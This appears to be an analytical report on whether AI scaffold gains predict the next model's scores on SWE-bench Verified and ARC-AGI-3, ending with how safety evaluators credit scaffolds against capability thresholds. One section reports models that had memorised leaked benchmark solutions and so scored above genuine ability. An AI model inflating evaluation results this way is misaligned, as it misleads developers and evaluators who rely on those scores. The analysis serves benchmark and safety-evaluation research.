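SWE-bench Verified is the best benchmark for checking the scaffold forecast against real releases, because several generations of models have scores on it with both a minimal scaffold and stronger ones. It is also the subject of one of the few dated forecasts that treat minimal and stronger scaffolds separately.

### How the tests score a repair

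The 500 problems come from 12 open-source Python projects. Willison (2026), in *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*, counts 231 from one of them, the web framework Django. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that each problem is scored with two sets of tests. One set fails on the old code and passes once the bug is fixed. The other passes both before and after the developers' fix, and catches repairs that break something else. A repair must pass every test in both sets, with no partial credit.

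Most minimal-scaffold scores come from mini-SWE-agent, whose complete code appears in a SWE-bench blog post (2025). The model gives one command per turn, and the scaffold cuts the middle out of any output longer than 10,000 characters. A run ends when the model submits its fix, takes 250 steps or spends $3. Even this loop includes some guidance, since the prompt recommends a workflow that runs from reproducing the bug to testing unusual cases.

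### AISI's comparison

AISI tracked the performance over time of the strongest model in a simple ReAct loop and the strongest model in the best scaffold built outside AISI. Scaffolded performance was higher, and the gap was widest in late 2024, when scaffolds gave "an almost 40% increase in average success rate".

AISI does not specify whether it means 40 percentage points or a rise of 40% over the lower score. Other results from the period fit the relative reading better. The best public scaffold with Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 62.2% of the problems, so a gap of 40 points would put the simple loop at about 22%. Pimpale and colleagues got 33% from that model in a simple scaffold, and Anthropic got 49%. A relative rise of 40% would put the loop at about 44%, between those two results, with a gap of 18 points. But AISI may have used a weaker loop than either, so it could still have meant percentage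 points.

More importantly, the newest and strongest model in the simple loop did not match even the previous generation's best agent. Public scores show the same pattern in two successions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 52.8% in mini-SWE-agent, well below the 62.2% that its predecessor had reached in a strong scaffold. Anthropic then got 70.3% from Claude 3.7 Sonnet by making several attempts and choosing among them, which Augment Code's *#1 open-source agent on SWE-Bench Verified by combining Claude 3.7 and O1* mentions. In mini-SWE-agent, Claude Sonnet 4 reached only 65% and Claude Opus 4 about 68%.

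The next-model claim therefore failed for this period, with a carry-over ratio below 1 in both successions. The shortfall is smaller if the forecast excludes repeated attempts. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored between 60.6% and 62.6% in ByteDance's own scaffold with one attempt per problem, and Claude Sonnet 4 passed that level in mini-SWE-agent. The gain that Claude Sonnet 4 did not match came from running the older model many times.

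The absorption claim still holds, because Claude Sonnet 4 also passed the 62.2% that Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached with its best scaffold, though this took two releases. The SWE-bench team's work also supports the claim. In March 2024 the team announced SWE-agent, a scaffold that solved 12.47% of the original SWE-bench. By July 2025, according to SWE-bench's news list, a simpler scaffold of about 100 lines of Python scored 65% on the Verified set. The problem sets differ, so only the direction of the change is comparable. On the timing claim, AISI's result means that the lag was longer than one generation, but it is equally consistent with a steady lag of two generations.

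AISI's chart may also make the older agents look better than they were when their models came out. It plots each model by release date, but outside developers often need months to build a good scaffold. If AISI plotted a later scaffold's score at the model's release date, a forecaster could not have known that score on that date. Leaderboard entries are also hard to inspect, because submitters do not have to document their systems in detail (Martinez and Franch, 2025, *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards*). Augment Code did describe its agent, which used OpenAI's o1 to choose among solutions from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The agent's score therefore depends on two models from two companies, and it is not obvious which model's successor it should forecast.

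### Why the two lines converged

In AISI's latest tests, of models up to October 2025, the lines had begun to converge. AISI suggests that scaffolds may have become less effective, that scores may have been nearing the benchmark's ceiling, or that developers may not yet have adapted to the new models. It does not choose between these explanations, but later results help to distinguish them.

The gap for Claude Opus 4.5 hardly reopened after its release, though it should have if developers only needed more time. Three months after the release, Wizwand's *Software Engineering on SWE-Bench Verified (SWE-Agent Metrics)* (2026) listed 77.8% in mini-SWE-agent, 78.2% in SWE-agent and 79% in OpenHands, another open-source scaffold. The gap was larger for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which the same table listed at 68.4% in mini-SWE-agent and 76% in SWE-agent. But two other runs of that model in mini-SWE-agent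 gave 70.0% and 72.8%, so part of this gap comes from how the evaluators ran the test. Developers may also have lost interest in the benchmark by then, in which case more time would not have reopened the gap.

A ceiling should matter least on the hardest problems. Vals AI, a company that tests models, sorts the problems on its archived SWE-bench leaderboard by how long a human would need to solve them. In mini-SWE-agent, GPT-5.5 solved only half of the 42 problems that would take a human one to four hours. That left plenty of room for a better scaffold to improve the result, but GPT-5.5 did almost the same in two commercial products, Codex and Factory. Across all 500 problems, it scored about 6 points lower in both products than in mini-SWE-agent.

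This is evidence that the ceiling isn't the whole explanation, but the sample is only 42 problems, which gives a standard error of almost 8 points. The products also did less work, and a product that stops early to save its customers money is not the best available scaffold. GPT-5.5 averaged $0.65 and under two minutes per problem in Codex, compared with $1.36 and seven minutes in mini-SWE-agent.

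The remaining possibility is that scaffolds add less to newer models on this kind of repair. METR's test of Claude Code and Codex also suggests this, and it did not depend on SWE-bench. But it would be a mistake to extend the result to other work, since scaffolds still made a large difference on GAIA in 2026.

### Apollo Research's forecasts

Pimpale and colleagues published their forecasts in February 2025, when the gap was still wide. They compared six methods, each based on either a model's training compute or its release date. Two predict the benchmark score directly. The other four first predict a measure of general ability, either the Elo rating or PC-1, and then derive the score from it. PC-1 is a single number that captures most of the variation in models' scores across many benchmarks.

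Pimpale and colleagues chose between the methods by testing them on 38 past models. The table gives the full results. Each figure is the typical error for the leading models, in percentage points.

| Starting point | Direct | Through Elo | Through PC-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 11.9 | 19.7 | 10.5 |
| Release date | 12.5 | 9.5 | 8.2 |

PC-1 with release dates did best, but many leading models lacked the necessary benchmark scores. Pimpale and colleagues therefore used release dates and Elo, in two steps:

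Elo = c × date + d

score = 1 / (1 + e^−(a × Elo + b))

The method first fits a straight line through the leading models, then applies an S-shaped curve that approaches 100%. It is therefore a refined version of the plain trend and does not assume that a later model will inherit a scaffold's gain. Scaffolds affect the forecasts only through the choice of data. For the "low-elicitation" forecast, Pimpale and colleagues used 17 models in their own simple scaffold. For the "high-elicitation" forecast, they added the best results from public leaderboards. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score is therefore 33% in the first forecast, while the second also includes its leaderboard score of 62.2%.

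The forecasts for January 2026 were 54% with a simple scaffold and 87% with a strong one. (The paper's introduction gives 55% and 85%.) The low forecast implicitly contradicted the next-model claim, because it put the best model of January 2026, several releases later, 8 points below what Claude 3.5 Sonnet had already achieved with a scaffold.

### How the forecasts turned out

The SWE-bench team ran the current models in mini-SWE-agent in February 2026. According to Willison, Claude Opus 4.5 scored highest of the models available in January, with 76.8%. OpenAI put the best score reported that month with a strong scaffold at 80.9%.

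| | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Simple scaffold, January 2026 | 54% | 76.8% |
| Strong scaffold, January 2026 | 87% | 80.9% |
| Gap between them | 33 points | 4 points |
| 90% with a strong scaffold | March 2026 | Between late February and September 2026 |
| 90% with a simple scaffold | January 2028 | By September 2026 |

The low forecast was 23 points too low and the high forecast was 6 points too high. The forecast date for reaching 90% with a strong scaffold was reasonable, and the actual date falls within the 95% interval that Pimpale and colleagues gave, October 2025 to September 2027. The forecast date for a simple scaffold was at least 16 months too late. By September 2026, ten models had scored above 90% with mini-SWE-agent, and the lag between strong and simple scaffolds, projected to be 22 months, was half a year at most.

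Part of the 23-point miss comes from the change of loop. Pimpale and colleagues stopped each run after 50 messages, while mini-SWE-agent allows 250 steps. In SWE-bench's tests, GPT-5 gained little after 30 steps, but Claude Sonnet 4 kept improving until about 100. Anthropic's longer-running scaffold beat Apollo's by 16 points with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. As a rough correction, subtracting all 16 points from 76.8% leaves about 61%, still 7 points above the forecast. This correction is probably too large, since Anthropic may have tested a better version of the model.

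The rest of the miss probably reflects reasoning models. Almost all the models behind the forecast were built before developers began training models to use a lot of inference compute. Pimpale and colleagues warned about this, and some of them thought that even their high forecast was too conservative. The forecasts turned out to be too conservative for simple scaffolds but not for strong ones. Reasoning training seems to have improved performance with simple scaffolds much more than with strong ones, which would make sense if it lets a model do for itself what a scaffold did before.

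A forecaster who took the scaffolded score of 62.2% as the next minimal-scaffold score would have been 15 points too low for the January 2026 result, a smaller miss than the trend's 23 points. This does not clearly favor the scaffold forecast, because its target was the next model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and it was 9 points too high for that model. Since scores were rising, a fixed forecast that started too high and ended too low would have been about right at some point in between.

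### Successive models in the same loop

Vals AI ran new models in mini-SWE-agent until September 2026, which gives a longer series. A public SWE-bench table lists the scores that developers reported for their own models in stronger set-ups. The next table combines these with the earlier results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's own score for GPT-5. According to the SWE-bench team, OpenAI got that score with Agentless, which proposes many edits and picks the best one. All scores are in percent.

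| Current model and successor | Current, minimal | Current, stronger set-up | Successor, minimal | Carry-over ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Sonnet 4 | 52.8 | 70.3 | 65 | 0.70 |
| GPT-5, GPT-5.1 | 69.0 | 74.9 | 69.8 | 0.14 |
| Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 | 76.4 | 80.9 | 78.2 | 0.40 |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 | 78.2 | 80.8 | 82.0 | 1.46 |
| Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 | 82.0 | 87.6 | 88.6 | 1.18 |
| Opus 4.8, Opus 5 | 88.6 | 88.6 | 97.0 | Undefined |

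AISI's historical pattern had ended by spring 2026, when Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in a minimal scaffold both beat their predecessors' scores in Anthropic's own set-up. This comparison is easier than AISI's, though, because Anthropic's later figures come from its standard configuration, not from the best scaffold anyone could build. Anthropic had earlier raised the Claude 4 models' scores above their standard ones by selecting among parallel attempts, so a stricter measure of the best scaffold would lower the ratios.

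Most of the gaps are also too small to give a reliable ratio. In the SWE-bench team's run, Opus 4.5 scored 76.8% and Opus 4.6 scored 75.6%, which makes the ratio for that succession −0.29 instead of 0.40, although the models and the type of loop are the same. The choice of problems also affects the ratio. Epoch AI points out that developers' published SWE-bench results sometimes leave out problems that would not run on their computers, and OpenAI used only 477 of the 500 for GPT-5. If the missing 23 count as failures, GPT-5's score falls to 71.5% and the ratio rises from 0.14 to 0.33.

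The size of the forecast's miss is more informative here than the ratio. A straight line through the two previous Opus scores, plotted by release month, provides a comparison for the scaffold forecast in each of the last three successions. Park, writing for the news site Forkast, still described Opus 4.8 as Anthropic's flagship on June 30, 2026, so Opus 5 came out in July at the earliest. The straight line would have passed 100% by then.

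| Successor | Actual score | Scaffold forecast | Straight line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 82.0 | 80.8 | 79.4 |
| Opus 4.8 | 88.6 | 87.6 | 83.9 |
| Opus 5 | 97.0 | 88.6 | 100 |

The scaffold forecast missed by 3.5 points on average and the straight line by 3.4. An S-shaped curve does slightly better than either because it predicts between 95.8% and 97.5% for Opus 5, depending on whether the model came out in July or August. The scaffold forecast was closer for the first two successors, which suggests that Anthropic's set-up contained some information about the next model. Three successions from one company cannot establish that, and the errors are not much larger than the noise in a single score.

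The forecast failed when more elaborate scaffolds no longer raised a model's score. Opus 4.8 scored 88.6% both in Anthropic's set-up and in mini-SWE-agent, so the forecast predicted no improvement, but Opus 5 gained more than 8 points. The forecast missed by more for OpenAI's models. GPT-5.5's best score on Vals AI's list was 82.6%, which it achieved in mini-SWE-agent, a minimal scaffold, rather than in Codex or Factory. GPT-5.6 Sol then scored 96.2% in mini-SWE-agent, 13.6 points higher.

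The lags are just as uneven. The next table shows how long it took for a model to reach each score in mini-SWE-agent, measured from release to release where possible.

| Score in a stronger set-up | First model to reach it in mini-SWE-agent | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| 62.2%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, late 2024 | Claude Sonnet 4 or Opus 4, May 2025 | About 6 months |
| 70.3%, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | Sonnet 4.5, September 2025, or Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 7 or 9 months |
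| 74.9%, GPT-5, August 2025 | Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | 3 months |
| 80.9%, Opus 4.5, November 2025 | Opus 4.7, April 2026 | 5 months |
| 87.6%, Opus 4.7, April 2026 | Opus 4.8, May 2026 | 1 month |

The second row has two answers because Sonnet 4.5 passed 70.3% in the SWE-bench team's run but not in Vals AI's. Cherny's advice to build for the model of six months from now looks sensible because most of the lags were between three and nine months. It is a weak forecasting rule, though, because the longest lag was several times the shortest. The lags seem to shrink over time, but the later scores come from less demanding set-ups, whose scores a new model can match sooner.

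### Faulty tests and leaked solutions

In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and advised other developers to do the same. It had audited 138 problems that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138. Some tests require details that the bug report doesn't mention. In one problem, the tests import a function called "get_annotation", so a correct repair fails if the agent gives that function another name. Other tests check for extra features, because the developers had fixed several bugs at once and the problem describes only one.

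The audit covered only problems that were already hard for o3, so its 59.4% amounts to about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole benchmark. If agents could not solve any of these, the highest possible score would be about 84%. The high forecast of 87% for January 2026 would then have been unreachable, and scaffolds could have added little to a best score of 80.9%. Epoch AI's SWE-bench page gives a lower estimate, that 5% to 10% of the problems have errors, which would put the limit between 90% and 95%.

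Opus 5 exceeded all of these limits. It solved 485 problems, so even if it solved every sound one, it also solved at least 67 of the 82 that OpenAI's reviewers considered faulty. Some of the faults may have been less serious than the reviewers thought, and a strong model may sometimes guess what a hidden test requires. The answers may also have been in Opus 5's training data.

OpenAI found direct evidence of such leaks. It had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash for up to 15 turns on each problem to see what they had memorized. All three could reproduce details of some problems or their solutions, including exact code. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. Its reasoning on one of them mentioned a later version of Django that introduced the option the hidden tests required.

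Those 31 problems are worth 6.2 points. In Vals AI's runs, GPT-5.2 scored 6.8 points higher than GPT-5, so leaked solutions could explain much of the improvement, although GPT-5 may have solved some of the same problems. Leaks raise the carry-over ratio if the newer model has memorized more solutions than the older one. A model has the same solutions memorized whether its scaffold is minimal or strong, so leaks mostly cancel out of the scaffold's gain but not out of the difference between generations. Faulty tests also raise the ratio, because they hold down the highest scores and so reduce the scaffold's gain. Both problems make the next-model claim look better than it is.

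The score ceiling and leaks are less of a problem for the earlier results. In late 2024 and early 2025, scores were far enough below the ceiling for scaffolds to show large gains, and new models still fell short of the old scaffolded scores. If leaks gave the new models an advantage, their failure to catch up is even stronger evidence against the claim that scaffolded performance forecasts the next model's capability. The 2026 ratios, which favor that claim, deserve much less trust.

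### Benchmarks for another test

OpenAI recommends SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. OpenAI found fewer and milder leaks there, and no model could recite a complete solution. According to Park, Opus 4.8 scored 69.2% and Claude Sonnet 5 scored 63.2% in mid-2026, so the benchmark could still register improvement.

SWE-rebench, another newer benchmark, ranks Claude Code alongside individual models, so it already has part of the necessary data. But Claude Code may hand some of its work to the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, and SWE-rebench suggests this as a reason for its ranking relative to Opus 4.5 alone. To isolate the scaffold's effect, evaluators would have to prevent this and keep the reasoning setting fixed. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, nearly doubled its SWE-rebench score when it switched to high effort.

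ProgramBench, which the SWE-bench team released in May 2026, offers a more demanding test. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash scored 30% on it with a team of agents and 20% alone, so the scaffold forecast, this time made before the result is known, is that its successor will score 30% alone.

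## Successive models on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzle games

By 2026, better scaffolds added little to the leading models' scores on SWE-bench Verified, which left almost nothing to forecast. But on ARC-AGI-3, a change of setup can move the same model's score by 30 points or more, so whether the forecast succeeds depends heavily on which setup counts as minimal. The official minimal setup gives a model no tools and little memory.

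### The games and the score

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games that the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit, released in March 2026. At each step the model receives a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colors and a list of legal actions. It gets no rules, list of objects or stated goal (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*). The model has to try actions, see what changes, work out what counts as winning, and plan how to win. Each game has several levels, and people who had never seen the games could solve all of them.

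The score, called Relative Human Action Efficiency, compares the number of actions the model takes on each level with a baseline from people playing for the first time. A model scores 100% if it completes every level of every game at least as efficiently as the baseline. Models lose points for taking more actions than the baseline, and so do most people. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.

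Rodionov (2026), in *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents*, adapted the score for a set of mazes by squaring the ratio of reference actions to actions used, so an agent that takes twice the reference number of actions gets a quarter of the points. Under a rule like this, a scaffold that only prevents wasted actions can raise the score a lot without helping the model solve anything new.

Anyone can download and study the 25 public games. ARC Prize keeps a semi-private set for its official scores and sends those games only to developers who agree not to retain the data. ARC Prize's *Official Testing Policy* describes the public games as harder, so semi-private scores should be higher. But in the official setup, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones. There is no reliable way to convert a score on one set into a score on the other.

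### Two official setups

ARC Prize now reports results from two setups. The Standard harness is the same for every developer's models and carries forward whatever notes the model chooses to keep during a game. The Provider Adapter uses the developer's own features for managing long conversations, which preserve the model's private reasoning between requests and condense the history when it grows too long. By default, ARC Prize doesn't let models run code in either setup. The Standard harness therefore offers less than the minimal scaffolds used on SWE-bench, where a model can save files and write programs.

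According to OpenAI, the setup in use in July 2026 discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the setup also discarded the oldest messages.

### From below 1% to 81%

When the benchmark came out, every leading model scored below 1%, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. The best scored 0.51%. In May, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. Claude Opus 4.8 led at the end of June with 1.5%, according to *Continual Harness* (Karten, 2026). The later scores in the table, also in percent, come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the dated list on ARC Prize's *Results* page, and the account of the December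 4 report in *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026).

| Model | Date of result | Minimal official setup | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | 0.4 | |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | By June 30 | 1.5 | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 9 | 7.8 | |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 24 | 30.2 | |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2 | 62.7 | 99.9 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October 13 | 49.8 | 97.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 9 | 81.2 | 97.7 |
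| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 17 | 70.3 | 100 |

The *Results* page lists one score per model and doesn't name the setup. Its figures for GPT-6 and Gemini 4 Argon match the Provider Adapter, so the 97.7% for Fable 5.2 presumably comes from there too. It is easy to compare scores from different setups by mistake. Many news stories compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, when the fair comparison uses Astra's 62.7%. TNW admits in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its own launch coverage made the same mistake.

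### GPT-5.6 Sol and its successor

On July 29, OpenAI published an experiment with Sol on the public games that kept the model's reasoning between actions and used compaction instead of deleting old messages. The score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced a sixth as many output tokens because it no longer had to work out the game again before every move. Five weeks later, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the Standard harness. If OpenAI's two settings count as the stronger scaffold, the next model scored higher than the older model did with that scaffold.

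Sol's 38.3% with the two settings comes from the public games and Astra's 62.7% on Standard comes from the semi-private ones, so the two scores can't be used to calculate a carry-over ratio. That would require Sol's score with the settings on the semi-private games, or Astra's Standard score on the public games. It is still fairly safe to conclude that Astra on Standard outperforms Sol with the settings. Sol scored 7.8% on the semi-private games without them, so they would have to add about 55 points there for Sol to match Astra, compared with the 25 points they added on the public games.

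The minimal setup itself may have improved between July and September. OpenAI described a record that lost its oldest messages as it grew. ARC Prize later described the model as keeping chosen notes "throughout the environment", meaning for the whole game. Both may describe the same software, but if the setup now keeps notes that it used to lose, some of the 55-point rise came from the setup and not from the model. TNW treats the July and September setups as the same. Rerunning Sol in the September setup would settle the matter, but ARC Prize still lists only the July score.

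Here too, extrapolating from earlier scores was a serious alternative to relying on OpenAI's experiment. GPT-5.5, Sol and Astra have results roughly two months apart. A straight line through the first two scores predicts about 15% for Astra, which is far too low, but an S-shaped curve predicts about 62%, almost exactly the real score. That is partly luck, since moving the GPT-5.5 result three weeks earlier lowers the S-curve's prediction to about 42%. Even so, a forecaster using only the earlier scores could have done at least as well as one who relied on the experiment.

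### Scaffolds built for the games

OpenAI's two settings were much weaker than the best scaffold available in July, Schema, which Zeng and colleagues introduced that month. Schema has a model write each game's rules as a program, test the program's predictions against what has happened so far, and use it to plan moves. The team reports scores on the public games of 95.4% with Sol and 99.0% with Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5. Both scores are somewhat inflated, because when a game scored below 80, the team reran it with a stronger model or more reasoning and kept the better result.

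The Schema results were poor forecasts of the next models' scores. Sol's result implied that its successor would score about 95% in a minimal setup, but Astra scored 62.7%. The 99.0% result implied a near-perfect score for the next Opus model, but Opus 5 scored 30.2%. The task sets differ again, but these misses of 33 and 69 points are much larger than the 15-point difference between the two sets that ARC Prize accepts when it checks an outside team's submission.

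Other teams got similar results on a variety of models. NVIDIA reported in 2026 that its AVO agent system raised Claude Opus 5 from 30% to 100%. The 30% matches the official semi-private score, but outside teams normally have access only to the public games, so the true gain on either set may be different. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* describes a general-purpose toolkit that keeps the game's history in a log file. The research behind that design found that looking up only the relevant parts of a log took between a sixth and a quarter of the tokens that Schema and a similar scaffold needed.

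A good scaffold can compensate for a much weaker model. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, ran a compressed open model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, on a single graphics card without internet access. Each agent tested guesses about a game in short bursts of actions and saved confirmed rules, rejected ideas and useful scripts in files. The system scored 75.6% on the public leaderboard of ARC Prize's 2026 competition. GPT-6.2 Astra, a far stronger model, scored 70.3% in the Standard harness, but on different games.

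Sol's scores on the 25 public games show where the gains come from, since the model and the games stay the same. Rodionov's figures are averages of two or three complete runs.

| Setup for GPT-5.6 Sol | Score (%) |
|---|---|
| Official setup, July 2026 | 13.3 |
| Retained reasoning and compaction, July 2026 | 38.3 |
| Rodionov's general agent, autumn 2026 | 89.6 |
| The same agent, asked to stop and report difficulties | 91.0 |
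| The same agent, with a script that restarts lost games | 93.3 |
| Schema, July 2026 | 95.4 |
| Rodionov's specialized scaffold, autumn 2026 | 97.9 |

The largest step is from 38.3% to 89.6%, and nothing in Rodionov's general agent was designed for these games. It runs in Codex, with files, a command line and Python, and a short script prompts it to continue if it stops early. Rodionov used the same agent for mazes and for ordinary command-line work. Besides its tools, the agent also had a picture of every frame and a written explanation of how levels and restarts work, among other advantages. But it is much closer than the Standard harness to what software engineers mean by a minimal scaffold. Sol's starting score is 13% if the Standard harness counts as minimal, and 90% if Rodionov's agent does.

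### A lasting advantage for specialized scaffolds

Rodionov tested whether stronger models still benefit from a scaffold built for the task. The specialized scaffold sorted the model's observations by level and attempt, required the model to keep a written description of how the game worked, and decided when to restart. It contained no rules or solutions for any game. The general agent had the same information and could have organized it in the same way. The table compares the specialized scaffold with the better version of the general agent, which was told to stop and report difficulties. The last column gives the gap on the logit scale.

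| Model and reasoning effort | General agent (%) | Specialized scaffold (%) | Gap (points) | Gap (logits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high | 34.9 | 53.2 | 18.3 | 0.75 |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 52.4 | 71.1 | 18.8 | 0.81 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra high | 77.3 | 92.2 | 14.9 | 1.25 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum | 91.0 | 97.9 | 6.9 | 1.51 |

The specialized scaffold's advantage over the general agent shrinks from about 18 points to 7 as the model improves, but doubles when measured in logits. The gap in points shrinks mostly because scores approach the maximum: with Sol at maximum effort, the general agent missed 9% of the available score and the specialized scaffold missed only about 2%. These results are therefore poor evidence that strong models outgrow specialized scaffolds. The specialized scaffold also used more tokens in every case, and Rodionov could not separate the effects of better procedures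 and extra computation.

Part of the advantage came from a simple rule in the written explanation, which was to restart after losing a game and avoid restarting otherwise. The models had this rule but did not always apply it well. When Rodionov had a script make that decision instead of the model, the general agent recovered between 34% and 60% of its deficit.

### Two carry-over ratios

Rodionov's results allow a proper carry-over ratio, because both models played the same games in the same scaffolds with the same reasoning setting. At extra-high effort, GPT-5.5 scored 50.5% in the plain version of the general agent and 71.1% in the specialized scaffold. Sol then scored 70.8% in the plain version:

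(70.8 − 50.5) / (71.1 − 50.5) = 0.99

The forecast was off by 0.3 points, and Sol used about a quarter as many tokens, weighted by price, as GPT-5.5 had in the specialized scaffold. This is the most accurate result for the next-model claim on any benchmark so far, but it is sensitive to the wording of the prompt. With the instruction to stop and report difficulties, the same calculation gives 1.33, so a change of a sentence or two moves the ratio by a third. Rodionov tested both models after Sol's release, so nobody made this forecast in advance. The public games had been available for months before then, and Sol's training may have included material about them. Rodionov hid the games' names from the agents, but a model could still recognize a game from its appearance.

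The official scores for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra give a very different answer. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter, and its successor scored 70.3% in the Standard harness. Assuming that ARC Prize used the semi-private games and the same Standard harness both times, the ratio is

(70.3 − 62.7) / (99.9 − 62.7) = 0.20

On the logit scale it is only 0.05. The forecast was almost 30 points too high. The plain trend did no better, since an S-shaped curve through the scores of Sol and GPT-6 Astra predicts 99% by mid-November. ARC Prize doesn't average several runs, so chance may account for some of the 7.6-point rise, but it can't explain a 30-point miss.

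The two ratios probably differ because the scaffolds added different things. Rodionov's specialized scaffold mainly added good working habits, which a later model can learn. The Provider Adapter adds memory, and no model can recall reasoning that the software has deleted. A better model can only write better notes or reconstruct more of its thinking before each move. GPT-6 Astra's results fit this explanation. In the Standard harness, its score rose from 38.6% at medium reasoning effort to 62.7% at maximum. TNW points out that it scored 96.7% with the Provider Adapter and reasoning effort set to none. The higher-scoring run also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

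The lags, like the ratios, are irregular. A model in the Standard harness passed Sol's 38.3% eight weeks after Sol's release, but after five months none had reached the 95.4% that Sol scored in Schema.

### Revealed or supplied ability

A scaffold may raise a model's score by revealing ability that an unusually bare setup had hidden, in which case the gain is weak evidence of what the next model will learn. Or the scaffold may be doing part of what the test is supposed to measure, work that the current model can't do itself. The higher score might then preview a real advance, but only if developers manage to teach the next model to do that work.

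The case that a scaffold reveals ability the model already had is strongest for OpenAI's two settings, which contain no information about the games. OpenAI also trains its models with their earlier reasoning available, so deleting that reasoning puts the models in an unfamiliar situation. ARC Prize's study in May found that GPT-5.5 correctly noticed a mirror effect in one game but kept drifting back to comparisons with Tetris, Pong and other games. ARC Prize saw this as a weakness in how the model turns observations into a theory, but a player that forgets its reasoning after every move might behave in much the same way. GPT-5.5 later averaged about 50% on the public games when run in Rodionov's plain general agent, which suggests that its official score of 0.4% greatly understated its ability.

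At the other extreme, some scaffolds rely on their builders having already worked out the game. In a test by ARC Prize and Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 with a hand-made scaffold scored 97.1% on a familiar game and 0% on an unfamiliar one. People had supplied the understanding, and none of it carried over to a new game, let alone a new model. ARC Prize (2026) reports that Tufa Labs, which won a mid-year prize for a small open model that plays by writing Python, found that hand-made tools hurt its results and credited its progress to better base models.

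Schema falls between these cases. It contains no solutions, but it tells the model how to do the modeling and planning. ARC Prize designed the games to test both, along with exploration and goal-setting. Schema's score therefore measures how well a model can follow a good method, not whether it would find one. The same is true of Rodionov's specialized scaffold.

GPT-6 Astra may have closed some of that gap by itself. ARC Prize observed that it reduced unfamiliar games to compact sets of logical rules and invented its own shorthand to track the state of play and plan moves. This resembles what Schema had prompted older models to do two months earlier. In March, ARC Prize had predicted that the best ideas from scaffolds would move into the models, as step-by-step reasoning had done. The observation supports the claim that models absorb these ideas, but it doesn't show that scaffolds caused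 the change, and older models may already have used such rules when they could remember them.

### The dispute over a generic setup

ARC Prize used a bare setup because a simple scaffold makes a model's weaknesses easier to see, and using the same one for everyone makes comparisons between companies fairer. Its policy is that no test-taker, human or machine, should benefit from extra information or strategy. François Chollet, who co-founded the organization, adds that ordinary people can play the games without special guidance, so an AI with general intelligence shouldn't need any either. ARC Prize lists scores from custom scaffolds on a separate community leaderboard and warns against treating them as progress toward general intelligence.

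OpenAI objected that a generic setup isn't neutral, because every test also measures choices about settings, prompts and memory, and a setup that discards reasoning penalizes models trained to rely on it. ChatGPT and Codex use retained reasoning and compaction, so a test without them measures something few customers will encounter. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* adds that ARC Prize may have tested Sol through an older type of connection that lacked features Anthropic's already offered. If so, the missing features explain part of the gap between Sol's 7.8% and Opus 5's 30.2%.

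Chollet conceded much of this. He ruled out scaffolds made for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but accepted general settings that are available to every customer and weren't developed for ARC-AGI-3. He said that using different settings for different companies creates "a potential parity issue", but he considers this acceptable if testers clearly report the settings and costs. The Provider Adapter implements this policy, and ARC Prize now publishes both results.

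That is a sensible compromise for comparing products, but it leaves two scores to check the forecast against. Schema scored 95.4% with GPT-5.6 Sol, which was 33 points above GPT-6 Astra's score in the Standard harness and 4.5 points below Astra's score with the Provider Adapter. A forecaster who chose between the two setups after seeing these results could call the same forecast a failure or a success.

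## How evaluators allow for better scaffolds

ARC Prize can publish two scores for a model and let readers choose between them, but a company deciding whether a model is safe to release needs a rule for which score counts. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the policies of 12 companies. Most of these policies set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that require stronger safeguards. If evaluators test a model only in a minimal scaffold, they may place it below a threshold that it could cross when other people run it with better software.

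### Three ways to credit a model

Evaluators can credit a model with its score in a common simple scaffold, its score in the best available scaffold, or the best-scaffold score plus a margin for future improvement. Suppose the evaluators consider a score of 60 or higher on some test dangerous. A model scores 42 in the common scaffold and 57 in the best one, and the evaluators expect better scaffolds to add another 8 points before they test again.

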